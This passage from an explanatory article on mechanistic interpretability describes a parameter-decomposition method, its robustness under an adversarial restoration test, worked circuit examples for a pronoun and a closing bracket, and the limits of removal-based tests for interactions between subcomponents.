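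The adversary does much more damage, and the decomposition withstands it only if the adversary has few steps to adjust its choices. The relative entropy between the original and altered predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report 67.2 when they set all the decomposed matrices to zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all the MLPs at once. Their method lost clearly less performance for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no clear lead when they matched the objectives.

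The method may not work yet for larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in models with more than four layers, the method produces subcomponents that are hard to interpret and work poorly for editing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by looking only for the subcomponents that process a chosen subset of the data.

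### A pronoun and a bracket

For the text "The princess lost", the decomposed model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the smallest set of subcomponents that could support this prediction, once with the adversary and once without it.

The circuit found without the adversary has six subcomponents in two paths. One path carries information about being female from "princess" to the next word through attention. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. The same six also work for "The lady lost". But when an adversary partly restores other subcomponents that the model uses on this prompt, the probability falls below 0.0005.

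With the adversary, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress other paths, which would predict different words. The smaller account is easier to read and gives the right answer, but it leaves out most of what the model does to produce it. They expect the same problem in much of the earlier research that finds circuits by removing everything else.

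After the text "< u , v", the model has to close the bracket, and it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two subcomponents with the largest estimated influence on this answer, separately and together. The last column shows the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), calculated from their probabilities.

| Removed | Probability of ">" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | 0.19 |
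| First | 0.158 | −1.67 |
| Second | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

Whether these two subcomponents interact depends almost entirely on the scale. In probability, the separate losses are 0.389 and 0.304. Their sum, 0.693, is larger than both the joint loss of 0.501 and the original probability. I is 0.19, which suggests that the subcomponents partly depend on each other. In log-odds, the separate losses add up to 3.19 and the joint loss is 3.22, so I is only −0.03.

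### Unused parts and parts in use

If a decomposition passed the removal test perfectly, one could remove any group of subcomponents unused on a given input without changing the output, as long as all the used ones stayed in place. The unused subcomponents would be separable in their effects simply because they would have none, alone or in combination.

This would not show that unused parts never interact with used ones. Suppose A and B are redundant, so either is enough. Counting A as used and B as unused passes the test, because B can be removed as long as A stays, and the opposite choice passes too. But A and B do interact, since I for the pair is −1 and B becomes essential once A is removed. A backup that did nothing until its name mover failed would also count as unused. Detecting it requires removing used parts as well, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested their circuit for completeness.

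Failing the test also does not prove that unused parts interact. The decomposed model has 9,767 subcomponents that are important on some inputs but unused on an average token. Suppose each shifted a score by 0.001, half of them up and half down, and the shifts added without any interaction. Removing a random half would typically change the score by about 0.05. An adversary that removed only the subcomponents that shift the score up would change it by 4.9, about 100 times as much.

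Bushnaq and colleagues recognize a similar problem: an adversary can exploit random interference from circuits not in use, so insisting on complete robustness could rule out decompositions most people would accept. They do not know how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the removals someone would realistically want to make. Such interference also makes it hard to tell how much of the damage after 320 steps comes from interactions.

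The test does not limit interactions among the parts in use. The model uses 205 subcomponents on an average token, which form 20,910 pairs, and it could combine them in any way. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network should tend to keep unrelated computations apart, since they would otherwise disturb each other. As a first check, they estimated how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same MLP neurons on the same token. Most pairs overlapped little. Many of the large overlaps were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that overlapped with almost all the others. One of the four layers had many more overlaps than the rest, possibly because its decomposition went wrong. They call the measure crude, and it does not show how much any of these overlaps changes the model's output.
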